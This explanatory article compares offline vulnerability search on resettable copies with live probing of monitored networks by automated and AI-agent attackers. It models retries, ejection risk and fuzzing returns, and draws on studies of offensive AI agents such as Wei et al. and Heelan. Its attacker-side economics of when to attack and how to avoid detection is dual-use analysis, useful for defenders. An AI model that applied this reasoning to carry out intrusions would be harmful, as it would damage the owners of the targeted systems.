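# Offline vulnerability search versus probing live targets in automated cyber offense

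## Attacking a copy and attacking a live system

Automated cyber offense is the use of software to find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them with little or no human direction. An attacker can do part of this work, called offline search, on its own machines. It obtains a copy of a program that the target runs, looks for flaws in the copy, and resets it after every failure, so a failed attempt uses only computing time. The rest, called live probing, involves scanning, testing or exploiting a system that someone else runs. A failed attempt there may leave a record or alert the owner, and the attacker may lose its route into the system.

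Security specialists distinguished between attacking a copy and attacking a live system for passwords long before AI systems could hack. Someone who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it on their own computer, as fast as the hardware allows, and nobody sees the wrong ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this case in *Offline Attack*. Someone without the file has to try guesses at the real login page, which may lock the account after a few errors. NIST defines this case in *Online Guessing Attack*. An offline attacker typically gets the file by eavesdropping on a login or breaking into a system, so even though the guessing is safe, it tends to depend on a risky first step.

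### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. NIST's *vulnerability* entry also includes weak security procedures and internal controls. The difference matters for offline search because an attacker can often download a company's software but not its procedures or internal controls. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability.

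A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. An N-day is a known vulnerability for which the vendor has issued a patch that some machines still lack. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time a machine remains unpatched the patch gap. They consider N-days more dangerous than zero-days in some ways, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

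Definitions of "zero-day" differ on whether a flaw must have been used against a live system. NIST's *zero day attack* requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown. Google's threat analysts use a narrower definition in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 zero-days for 2025, all of them flaws that attackers had used against real victims before a patch was public. Offline search of a copy could find thousands of unknown flaws without changing that count, which rises only when someone uses a flaw on a live target and someone else discovers the attack.

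NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it take actions at its own discretion. A hacking agent's tools might be a command line and a debugger. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next one.

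NIST defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an alert as a notification that an attack on those systems is under way or has been directed at them. An alert is meant to prompt someone to act, whereas a log entry that nobody reads does the attacker no immediate harm, although investigators may come back to it months later. The attacker's own copy of a program can also produce logs, but only the attacker reads them.

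### The stages of an attack

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker actions, grouped by aim. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the current version, which lists 15 aims for attacks on ordinary business networks. This version also adds entries for techniques that rely on AI and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Seven stages are enough to compare offline and live work.

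| Stage | What the attacker wants | Possible on a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Information for planning the attack | Partly: public sources need no contact with the target, scanning does |
| Finding a flaw | A vulnerability in something the target runs | Yes, if the attacker can get the software |
| Building an exploit | A working way to use the flaw | Yes, on the same condition |
| Entering | A first foothold in the network | Rehearsal only |
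| Moving between machines | Higher permissions and a route to valuable systems | Rehearsal only, though the attacker can build single exploits beforehand |
| Keeping access | A foothold that lasts | Rehearsal only |
| Taking data | The files themselves, outside the network | No |

Scouting doesn't always involve touching the target. An attacker can learn a good deal from public websites and databases. MITRE's *Active Scanning* (2020) covers scouting in which the attacker sends network traffic to the victim's systems to see how they respond. Defenders can watch for this traffic, and MITRE recommends looking for unusual data flows.

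Finding flaws has been automated for longer than any other stage. In fuzzing, a computer runs a program over and over on generated inputs, many of them malformed. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "bug oracle" for the program that decides whether each run broke a stated security rule. In early fuzzers, the rule was that the program must not crash. Most offline work with AI agents also combines unlimited attempts with an automatic check, commonly called a verifier.

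The attacker can then build the exploit on their own machines too. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, each agent working on Windows flaws attacked a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can discard and rebuild. The machine ran the exact vulnerable version of Windows Server, and the agent's code had no network access. A checker then ran the finished exploit on a fresh virtual machine that the agent had never touched. An agent can crash such a copy repeatedly without harming itself or anyone else.

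Defenders can do little about any of this while it goes on. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) says that much of it happens out of the target's sight, and therefore focuses detection on the moment when someone uses an exploit. At that point of entry, the exploit runs against a machine that the attacker did not set up and whose configuration the attacker may have guessed wrong.

After breaking in, the intruder has to learn its surroundings. It can't buy a copy of a particular company's network, with its forgotten servers and reused passwords, so it has to explore the live one, and the defender's software may log what it does. It collects account names and passwords and uses them to reach more machines. It also needs a channel for sending instructions to the machines it has taken over, and later a way to move the stolen files out. Most of this work remains even with a perfect exploit. Xiao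 and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that a real N-day campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection, all of which take time and resources.

### Heelan's three properties

The security researcher Sean Heelan used this difference to argue about what AI will automate first. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), he asked which parts of an intrusion an organisation could scale up simply by paying for more computation. He calls a task "industrialised" when an organisation's progress on it is limited by the number of tokens it can spend, rather than by the number of skilled hackers it employs. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and its use is priced by the token.

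Heelan names two requirements. First, an agent must be able to search the space of possible solutions without human help, which takes an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to react sensibly to what it finds. With a weaker model, using more tokens just produces more of the same mistakes. Second, the agent must be able to verify its solution with a check that is accurate, fast and free of human judgement. Exploit building meets both requirements almost perfectly. In some of Heelan's tests, agents attacked a small JavaScript interpreter that could not make network connections in normal use. If a connection arrived after the exploit ran, the exploit had worked, and no expert had to look at it.

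He then adds a third property: whether an agent can solve the problem offline and use the solution afterwards. If it can, the task suits the large-scale search that current models do well. The task is harder if the agent has to find the solution while interacting with the real environment and some actions end the search permanently. Heelan puts breaking in through an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data in this group. The agent has to do some of the searching inside the victim's network, where a wrong step can get it detected and thrown out, and may expose the entire operation.

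On the third property, Heelan claims only that his experiments, which traded tokens for coverage of a search space, provide little information about the live stages of an intrusion. He does not claim that agents cannot carry them out. Yet at the start of his essay, he urges readers to assume that token throughput will soon limit a group's ability to write exploits, break into networks and remain in them. He has direct evidence for exploits, but for the rest he relies on an analogy with site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large production systems running. An agent doing that job also works on a live system that it cannot reset, and it can fail permanently, for instance by deleting the main database. Heelan reasons that if models can learn such work, it would be odd if the comparable hacking tasks proved impossible.

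He therefore proposes a "canary". If companies succeeded in selling agents that do this engineering work using general-purpose models, that would be a sign that the same models could operate inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the work. The analogy is good but incomplete because, unlike an engineer working on a production database, an attacker faces an opponent who tries to find and remove them.

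### Stateful and non-stateful environments

A group from Princeton, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine had drawn a closely related distinction eight months earlier. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) sorts an agent's environments by whether the attacker can undo its actions. A stateful environment keeps the effects of past attempts, and these affect what happens next. The paper's example is a login page that locks accounts after repeated failures. A non-stateful environment can be reset to its starting point or exists in many identical copies. Reverse engineering a program on one's own computer is an example, since every attempt starts from the same state.

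The paper formalizes the distinction using k, the number of times an agent may start a task afresh. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can raise k as long as it is willing to pay for the computation. In a stateful environment, k = 1. The agent can still issue many commands and read their results until it succeeds or reaches a set number of rounds, but it cannot start over if it gets into a bad position. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing a stateful target should improve its agent as far as possible on practice material, then attempt the real attack once.

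Setting k to 1 is a simplification, because an attack may continue after a failure with lasting effects. An account lock may expire, and an attacker whose address has been blocked may have another. Heelan considers a harsher condition, in which one action ends the attack. A live network is nearly always stateful in the sense of Wei and colleagues. Whether it is also unforgiving in Heelan's sense depends on who is monitoring it and how they respond.

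Wei and colleagues list, among the non-stateful cases, an agent that imitates QakBot, malware that guesses passwords for network services. This is hard to reconcile with the example of the login page that locks accounts, unless the services have no lock or the agent is practising on copies of them. The attacker does much the same thing in both examples, so whether a case counts as stateful depends on the system being attacked.

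The verifier, by contrast, often still works on a live system. Wei and colleagues observe that an attacker usually knows when it has succeeded, because it has gained access or holds information it should not have. So the live stages may satisfy Heelan's second requirement and fail only on the third property. Keeping access is harder to verify, because an intruder can check that its foothold still works but cannot quickly test whether the defenders have seen it and are waiting.

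### Between the copy and the live system

Offline search and live probing are two ends of a range, and attackers have reason to move work towards the offline end. Wei and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which an attacker scouts a target, duplicates its behaviour and trains an agent on the duplicate. States appear to do something similar with human hackers. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes a secret Chinese training platform, part of a system called "Expedition Cloud", on which attackers practise against replicas. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has likewise warned that China's hacking teams may sometimes rehearse on replicas of a defender's own network. A replica lets the attacker make some mistakes where the defender can't see them. But it can only be as accurate as the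 scouting behind it, and scouting that goes beyond public sources is live work.

Live intrusions can also supply material for offline search. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign whose targets included technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. They attribute the campaign to operators linked to China. The operators could search any stolen code for new vulnerabilities at their own pace and use them against the companies' customers.

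Live targets also differ in how closely they are watched. Many organisations run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that watches for suspicious behaviour and can block it. Most routers, switches and security appliances at the edge of a network lack EDR, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 is probably too low. A clumsy action on an unwatched router may set an attacker back no more than a crash on its own virtual machine would, while the same action on a well-watched server could waste months of preparation.

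In an offline search, each failure uses a little computing time, and one success may be very valuable. Investors use the term convex exposure for a position with capped losses and much larger possible gains, which favors whoever can make the most attempts. But an exploit brings no gain until someone uses it, and using it takes the attacker into live systems, where failures can lead to much larger losses. Does the whole attack still offer small losses and large gains once those live stages are included?

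## How the cost of failure changes the value of repeated attempts

The value of repeated attempts depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails and whether they can try again. Simple probability models show how much each factor matters. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

### Convex exposure

A payoff is convex if its curve bends upwards when gain or loss is plotted against the outcome of an uncertain event. A good surprise then adds more than an equally large bad surprise takes away. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, has written at length about such payoffs. In the opening of *Antifragile*, he calls something antifragile if it has "more upside than downside from random events", and fragile if the reverse holds.

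Taleb (2012), in *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, argues that trial and error produces discoveries in research only where the gains are large and the errors are small or harmless. His example is a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it is an improvement. The cook has "the option, not the obligation" to keep each result, so a bad batch wastes only a spoonful of chickpeas. An attacker searching its own copy of a program has the same option. Taleb warns that trial and error does not work everywhere, because some errors cause plane crashes.

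Jensen's inequality formalizes this benefit. For a convex function F and an uncertain quantity X, the average of F(X) is at least as large as F applied to the average of X. Taleb uses the function F(x) = max(x, 0), which describes someone who keeps a positive result and otherwise takes zero. If X is equally likely to be +10 or −10, its average is 0 and F(0) = 0, but F(X) averages 5 because it is 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Taleb calls this difference the convexity bias. If the outcomes spread out to +20 and −20, the average of X is still 0, but the bias doubles to 10.

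The same spread makes no difference on average to a person who must accept every result, because the gains and losses cancel out. For a person whose losses count double, it lowers the average from −5 with the narrow spread to −10 with the wide one. Variation therefore helps an attacker who can discard failures and hurts one whose losses from failure outweigh the gains from success.

### Keeping the best of many tries

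Variation between attempts helps someone who can discard failures, because they can keep only the best result. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, and their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, calculates that the highest and lowest of 100 samples from such a distribution are on average about 5.0 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the best attempt is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

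As the writer Gwern explains in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the expected maximum of a sample from a standard normal distribution can be converted to any other normal distribution by multiplying by the new standard deviation and adding the new mean. For the same number of attempts, an attacker who doubles the spread of an agent's attempts therefore doubles the expected lead of the best one over the average.

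Making more attempts helps much less. By Cook's figures, going from 50 draws to 100 raises the expected best by only about 11%. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected largest of n draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. By this formula, an attacker would need more than two million draws to double the lead from 100 draws without changing the spread.

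When only the best of many attempts matters, an erratic agent can be more useful than a steady one, even if it is worse on average. Suppose both agents' scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the steady agent and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 for the erratic one. Over 100 attempts, the steady agent's best score averages 2.5 and the erratic agent's averages 4.0. With one attempt each, the steady agent scores 1 point higher on average. An attacker might sensibly use the erratic agent on its own copy of a program and the steady one on the victim's network.

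The calculation assumes the attacker can recognise the best attempt, which requires a good verifier. It also assumes a normal distribution, but Taleb thinks research returns are far more lopsided, with perhaps one trial in a thousand producing half of the total benefit. If the value of exploits varies that much, extra attempts are worth more than a normal distribution would imply. For example, under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a standard model of lopsided outcomes, doubling a large number of attempts raises the expected value of the best one by about 41%.

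### Repeated attempts on a copy

Many hacking tasks have no second-best result, because the exploit either works or it doesn't. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Researchers who test AI agents use pass@k to mean the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, pass@k is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

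Variation still matters when the result is all or nothing, because it changes the success probability p. Suppose an attempt works only if its quality passes some threshold. If the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the agent's average, p is 1%, and doubling the spread raises it to about 12%. On an easy task, where the threshold is one standard deviation below the average, doubling the spread lowers p from 84% to 69%. A wider spread therefore helps mainly on tasks the agent usually fails.

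Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of an attempt, and V the value of a success. An attempt brings in pV on average, so it is worth making when pV > c. A failure on an offline copy costs the attacker c but changes nothing else, so if the first attempt was worth making, so is the next. An attacker who continues until one succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average and earns an average profit of V − c/p.

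Suppose an attempt costs $10 and a working exploit is worth $100,000. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker spends $1,000 on average to get an exploit and nets $99,000. An attacker who stops after 300 attempts can lose at most $3,000. Trying remains worthwhile until the chance of success falls below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Taleb applies the same reasoning to research, advising researchers to cut the cost of each trial and then run as many trials as possible.

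Offline search also lets an attacker save partial progress, for example by saving a virtual machine's state after each step that works. Taleb compares this to a cliquet, a financial option that periodically locks in its gains, and claims that five one-year options in a row are worth far more than a single five-year option. If an exploit needs 32 steps, each with a 50% chance of working, an attacker who saves after every successful step needs 64 attempts at individual steps on average. If every failure sent the attacker back to the beginning, one success would take more than four billion runs on average.

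### Repeated attempts on a live target

Besides succeeding or failing harmlessly, an action on a live network can end the campaign. Let p be the chance that an action succeeds and q the chance that it ends the campaign. The value of q depends on how closely the defender watches and how fast they respond. With the remaining probability, 1 − p − q, the action fails harmlessly and the attacker can act again.

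Uneventful actions only delay the outcome. Of the actions that settle the matter, a share p/(p + q) are successes, and that is the most the attacker can hope for, however many actions it takes. With p = 1% and q = 5%, one decisive action in six is a success, so the chance of success can never exceed 17%. After n actions it is

[p/(p + q)] × [1 − (1 − p − q)^n].

The table compares this with the offline case. In the last column, the defender never ejects the attacker but adapts, so each failure makes the next attempt 5% less likely to work.

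| Attempts | On a copy (p = 1%) | Live (p = 1%, q = 5%) | Defender adapts (p starts at 1%, q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 16.7% | 18.2% |

For the first ten attempts, an attacker does almost as well on the live target as on an offline copy. After 50, further attempts on the live target add little to its chance of success, but most of the gains from working on the copy are still to come.

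Since the ceiling depends only on the ratio of p to q, an attacker who slows down, halving both chances for each hour of work, does not raise it. To reach a 95% chance of success with p = 1%, the attacker would have to reduce q to about 0.05%, a hundredth of its value in the example. Suppose instead that bolder actions double p to 2% but triple q to 15%. On a copy, where q doesn't matter, this raises the chance of success within 100 attempts from 63% to 87%, but on the live target it lowers the ceiling from 17% to 12%.

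The profit calculation needs one more quantity. L is what the attacker loses when the defender stops the campaign, such as an exploit that no longer works anywhere. It doesn't include the lost chance of breaking into this target, which the model already counts. An action now pays when

pV > qL + c,

and an attacker who carries on until the campaign succeeds or ends earns (pV − qL − c)/(p + q) on average.

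In the earlier example, an action costs $10, success is worth $100,000, p = 1% and q = 5%. If ejection costs nothing further (L = 0), each action is still worth $990 on average and the attacker should go ahead. The risk of ejection lowers the value of the whole campaign from $99,000 to $16,500, but losses remain small. If L = $20,000, each action loses $10 on average. A loss one-fifth the size of the prize is enough to make the attack unprofitable because ejection is five times as likely as success.

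A live attack can therefore keep its convex exposure if the attacker loses little when it is thrown out. The value of q limits how often the attacker wins, while qL determines whether it should attack at all. The attacker can stop before any action, but it cannot take back an action the defender has noticed, whereas Taleb's cook can throw away a bad batch before anyone else tastes it.

*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) classifies these cases more strictly, by how extreme the possible losses and gains are. A payoff counts as antifragile only if large gains are possible and large losses are not. All-or-nothing payoffs count as merely robust, because neither side has extremes. On this scheme, a search for one exploit with a fixed price is robust, and a search that may turn up anything from a worthless crash to a very valuable exploit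 is antifragile. The paper classes payoffs with both extreme gains and extreme losses as fragile, and more so when there is an absorbing barrier, a state the player cannot leave. A live campaign with a large prize, a large L and permanent ejection falls into this more fragile group.

### Adapting defenders and long intrusions

A defender can limit the attacker's chances without ejecting the attacker. In the table's last column, p falls from 1% to 0.95% after the first failure, then to about 0.90%, and so on, as it might if the defender fixed weaknesses that the attempts had exposed. Even over an infinite number of attempts, the individual chances add up to only 20%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is a little over 18%.

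If p fell more slowly, success could become certain in theory, though this may mean little in practice. Suppose the second attempt has half the first attempt's chance of success, the third has a third of it, and so on. The sum of these chances is infinite, so an attacker who never stopped would eventually succeed. But starting from p = 1%, reaching even odds would take roughly 10³⁰ attempts.

The attacker may learn from failures too. If each failure instead raised p by 5%, with q fixed at 5%, the ceiling would rise from 17% to about 29%. So whether repeated live attempts become more or less promising depends partly on whether the attacker or the defender learns faster.

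Most intrusions also require many successes in a row. If an intrusion takes 32 steps, each of which works at the first attempt but carries a 2% risk of ejection, the intruder survives all 32 with probability 0.98³², or 52%. At 5% risk per step, the probability falls to 19%. To survive nine times in ten, the intruder would have to keep the risk to about 0.33% per step.

These figures overstate the attacker's chances because they don't account for ordinary mistakes. If only half of its actions advance the intrusion, and every action carries a 2% risk of detection, the chance of completing a given step is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or 96%. The chance of completing all 32 steps falls from 52% to 29%. On a copy with saved states, the same mistakes would only double the number of attempts. On a live network, each mistake that a more competent agent avoids therefore saves an attempt and also removes a chance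 of detection.

These calculations concern a single target. An attacker that can move on to another victim after each ejection faces different odds if L is small and one defender's discovery of the attack doesn't warn the others.

### What retries were worth to an agent

Wei and colleagues measured the value of retries on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The tasks came from three benchmarks. InterCode CTF draws on a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 tasks from New York University's annual contest, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. By default, the agent attempted each task 12 times, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt.

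The researchers estimated pass@k by counting. If s of the 12 runs on a task succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(12 − s, k)/C(12, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose three runs succeeded, so that pass@1 is 25%. There are 66 possible pairs of runs, 36 of which contain no success, so pass@2 is 45%. Wei and colleagues then averaged over tasks.

On 36 InterCode test tasks, the agent's average success rate on one attempt was 58%. The researchers gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, costing less than $36, to raise that rate without outside help. In the best method, the model read the record of each failed run and wrote itself advice for the next one. This raised the success rate to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The budget covered up to 15 such attempts, or 33 plain retries.

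Both methods require a fresh start after each failure, so for stateful targets the researchers tried to raise the first-attempt score instead, by allowing more rounds or by preparing the agent beforehand. These changes helped less. Having the model redesign its own workflow reduced the average number of failed tasks from 16.2 to 13.2 out of 36 after two revisions, while ten attempts with self-written advice reduced it to 6.7. Allowing more than 40 rounds brought no further improvement.

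Another kind of preparation shows why variation matters. The researchers trained the model on 33 of the agent's successful runs on practice tasks. After ten passes through these runs, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks, but its attempts became more alike and its score over many attempts fell. On the test tasks, it got stuck repeating the same response about twice as often as before. Such training might suit an attacker with one chance at a live target, but it would be a poor choice for one who can retry on a resettable copy.

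The gain of over 40% applies only to the easiest benchmark. On a single attempt with 20 rounds, the agent solved about 3 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6 or 7 of the 200 NYU tasks. The 2024 model is far weaker than those of late 2026, so its absolute scores matter less than how they changed with retries.

### Where the models and the experiment fall short

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The InterCode results contradict this. Plain retries left about 15.1 of the 36 tasks unsolved after one attempt, 11.5 after two and 7.0 after ten. If every attempt at every task had had the same 58% chance, ten attempts would almost certainly have solved all 36.

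The agent solved 24% of the remaining tasks on its second attempt, but only 4% of those remaining on its tenth. The rate fell because the agent solved the easier tasks first, leaving those it could rarely or never do. Nobody was defending these tasks, but an outsider who looked only at the success rate might think a defender was adapting.

Retries also reduced some kinds of failure more than others. Failures caused by badly formatted output almost disappeared, falling from 2.4 tasks to 0.1 over ten attempts, while failures caused by the agent repeating itself barely changed, going from 0.9 to 0.8. In a run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent got stuck at the fifth and gave the same answer until the end, so those later rounds were effectively a single attempt.

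Wei and colleagues acknowledge that returns diminish, noting that average success after k attempts often follows the curve exp(a·k^−b). (They print both constants as negative, but b has to be positive for success to rise with k.) Fitting this curve to the results for one and ten attempts implies that the agent would need roughly 360 attempts to solve 95% of the tasks. If attempts were identical and independent, it would need four. Extrapolating that far from ten attempts is risky, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone budgeting for a search. Fuzzing of real programs also shows diminishing returns.

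Offline search can therefore have a ceiling too. Suppose half of all programs contain a flaw that an agent finds with probability 1% per attempt, and the other half contain none that it can find. The success rate across all programs can never exceed 50%. After 300 failures on one program, the chance that it has a findable flaw is about 5%. If each attempt costs $10 and an exploit is worth $100,000, the attacker should give up after about 460 failures, having spent around $4,600. Unlike an attacker who reaches the ceiling on a live target, this one loses only the money spent on computing and can move on to another program.

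The experiment treats stateful targets too strictly in one respect, because a real attacker can often survive a few failures, and a few attempts make a large difference. In the InterCode results, one plain attempt solved about 58% of the tasks, five solved about 75%, and ten solved about 81%. An attacker with five attempts would therefore get about three-quarters of the improvement that ten attempts give over one.

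The treatment is too lenient in another respect. The agent could take 20 or more actions within its one attempt without alerting anyone, because the tasks had no defender. If each round had carried a 5% risk of ejection, the agent would have survived 20 rounds only 36% of the time and 40 rounds 13% of the time. Longer runs helped the agent in this experiment but could well hurt it on a monitored network.

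## Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits on local copies

Fuzzing is the cheapest form of offline search, and researchers have measured how quickly its returns diminish. AI agents cost far more per attempt, but they find flaws that fuzzers miss and can turn some of them into exploits. Both need a good verifier.

### The fuzzing loop

Most modern fuzzers track their coverage, the parts of the program that their inputs have reached, and use it to decide what to try next. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two of the most popular, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer. A fuzzer of this kind repeats five steps:

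1. It picks an input from a stored collection, such as a small image file for a program that reads images.
2. It makes random changes to that input.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which branches of the code the run takes.
4. If the run takes a new branch, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the crash and saves the input that caused it.

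The fourth step preserves partial progress. An input that gets past a program's first check becomes the starting point for getting past the second, so the fuzzer doesn't have to guess its way past both at once.

Checking only for crashes misses some bugs, because a program can read or write the wrong part of memory and keep running. So testers often build the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors and forces a crash when one occurs.

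In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran AFL with this tool for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. The fuzzer tried 973 million inputs, about 1,600 a second, and none of them caused a crash. Because these failed attempts ran on a disposable copy, they used up a week of computing but did no other harm. A verifier checked the results automatically, which would have taken a person 31 years at one second per result.

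### Why returns fall

Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes. Common species turn up almost immediately, but rare ones take much longer. Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If f₁ paths have each appeared exactly once among n inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly f₁/n.

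After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs in the libjpeg-turbo run, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once, which implied an expected wait of about a minute and a half for a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

An input that exposed a memory error would count as a new species, so f₁/n is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes such an error. An attacker could use this limit to decide when to give up. The fuzzer's own display is a worse guide because chance affects it strongly. After 24 hours, it showed that the fuzzer had found its last new path only 31 seconds earlier.

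The same model explains why extra computing power often disappoints. If pᵢ is the chance that one input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

which is the success formula for repeated attempts, added up over all the flaws. Suppose that one input in a thousand triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the next, and so on, with each flaw ten times as rare as the last. Each new flaw then takes about ten times as many inputs. Ten machines would find the flaws that one machine finds in a tenth of the time, but running them for the full time would add only about one flaw.

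Böhme and Falk found this pattern in real software. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and repeated each run four times. They did the same for 25 test programs with known vulnerabilities, but with 20 repetitions. They also ran AFL on six other programs, mostly for 96 hours, with ten repetitions. The experiments used more than four years of processor time.

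For the programs with known vulnerabilities, the number of extra vulnerabilities found in a fixed time rose linearly as the number of machines grew exponentially, and a linear fit explained over 97% of the variation. Progress was even slower in some of the AFL runs. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Finding the same bugs faster was much easier than finding new ones. In six hours, one machine found crashes in 166 of the runs on OSS-Fuzz programs, and 512 machines would need less than a minute to do the same. In reading notes on the paper, Reid (2020) quotes its comparison of finding new bugs to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to find than the last.

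Böhme and Falk estimated how long 512 machines would take by dividing the timings from ordinary runs by the number of machines, which assumes that all the machines share their discoveries instantly. A real cluster would do somewhat worse. They also removed the sample inputs that the OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because with those inputs the fuzzer often had little left to discover.

In the paper's example, Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. Under the law, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most about five more. With 5 million machines, twice as many as Google used, the attacker should expect to find less than one.

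### Speed and creativity

How quickly returns fall depends on who or what is searching. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate of discovery after t weeks as

R = C·t^(−α),

where C is the initial rate and α measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. They take α to be between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers that make random changes without looking at coverage. For the people who report flaws to companies for rewards, known as bug bounty hunters, α is about 0.4 for the whole group.

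The table applies the formula with their estimates of C, about 85.5 for the fuzzer and 6 for the bounty hunters. For the fuzzer it uses α = 3, the value that reproduces their estimate.

| Week | Simple fuzzer, discoveries per week | Bounty hunters, discoveries per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 52 | 0.0006 | 1.2 |

The fuzzer starts far ahead, but from the first week onwards it would find only about 43 flaws even if it ran forever. The bounty hunters overtake it after about 16 weeks and have found roughly 97 flaws by the end of the year. These figures are rough because Lohn and Jackson estimated C for the fuzzer from crashes in one video program and C for the bounty hunters from reward schemes for other software.

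The value of α also determines how many more flaws an attacker finds by buying more computing power. When α is below 1, the total number of flaws found keeps growing as a power of the number of attempts. With α = 0.4, doubling the attempts eventually yields about 52% more flaws. When α is above 1, the total approaches a ceiling, and doubling the attempts soon adds almost nothing. When α is exactly 1, each doubling adds the same number of flaws, which is the law Böhme and Falk observed for coverage-guided fuzzers.

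Lohn and Jackson also consider two hypothetical AI systems. One works ten times as fast as the bounty hunters, and the other is more creative, with an α one-tenth as large. If the faster system makes ten times as many attempts per week, it finds about 390 flaws in its first year, against 270 for the creative one, but the creative system takes the lead after about three years. An attacker who needs one flaw this month would prefer the faster system, while one planning a long campaign might do better with the creative one.

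Fuzzing continues to find bugs in software that keeps changing. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, the second in 20%, and the 26th in just under 5%. After that, the rate settled around a median of 2.19% and rarely fell to zero, even after thousands of sessions. Developers were adding code throughout, and the paper cites an earlier study that traced 77% of such bugs to recent changes, so some of the later discoveries were new flaws.

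### Where more computing power stops helping

Some flaws are out of reach for a fuzzer at any practical scale. Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this in *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* on 54 vulnerabilities it assembled from 22 Java projects. The team ran Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer, on 3 processor cores for 12 hours per target and on 50 cores for 24 hours. Each configuration triggered 8 of the 54 vulnerabilities.

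The fuzzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes on half the targets. It never reached the vulnerable code for 46% of the flaws, and for another 39% it reached the code without triggering the flaw. Many of these flaws required an input with a precise internal structure, such as a valid archive file, which random changes almost never produce.

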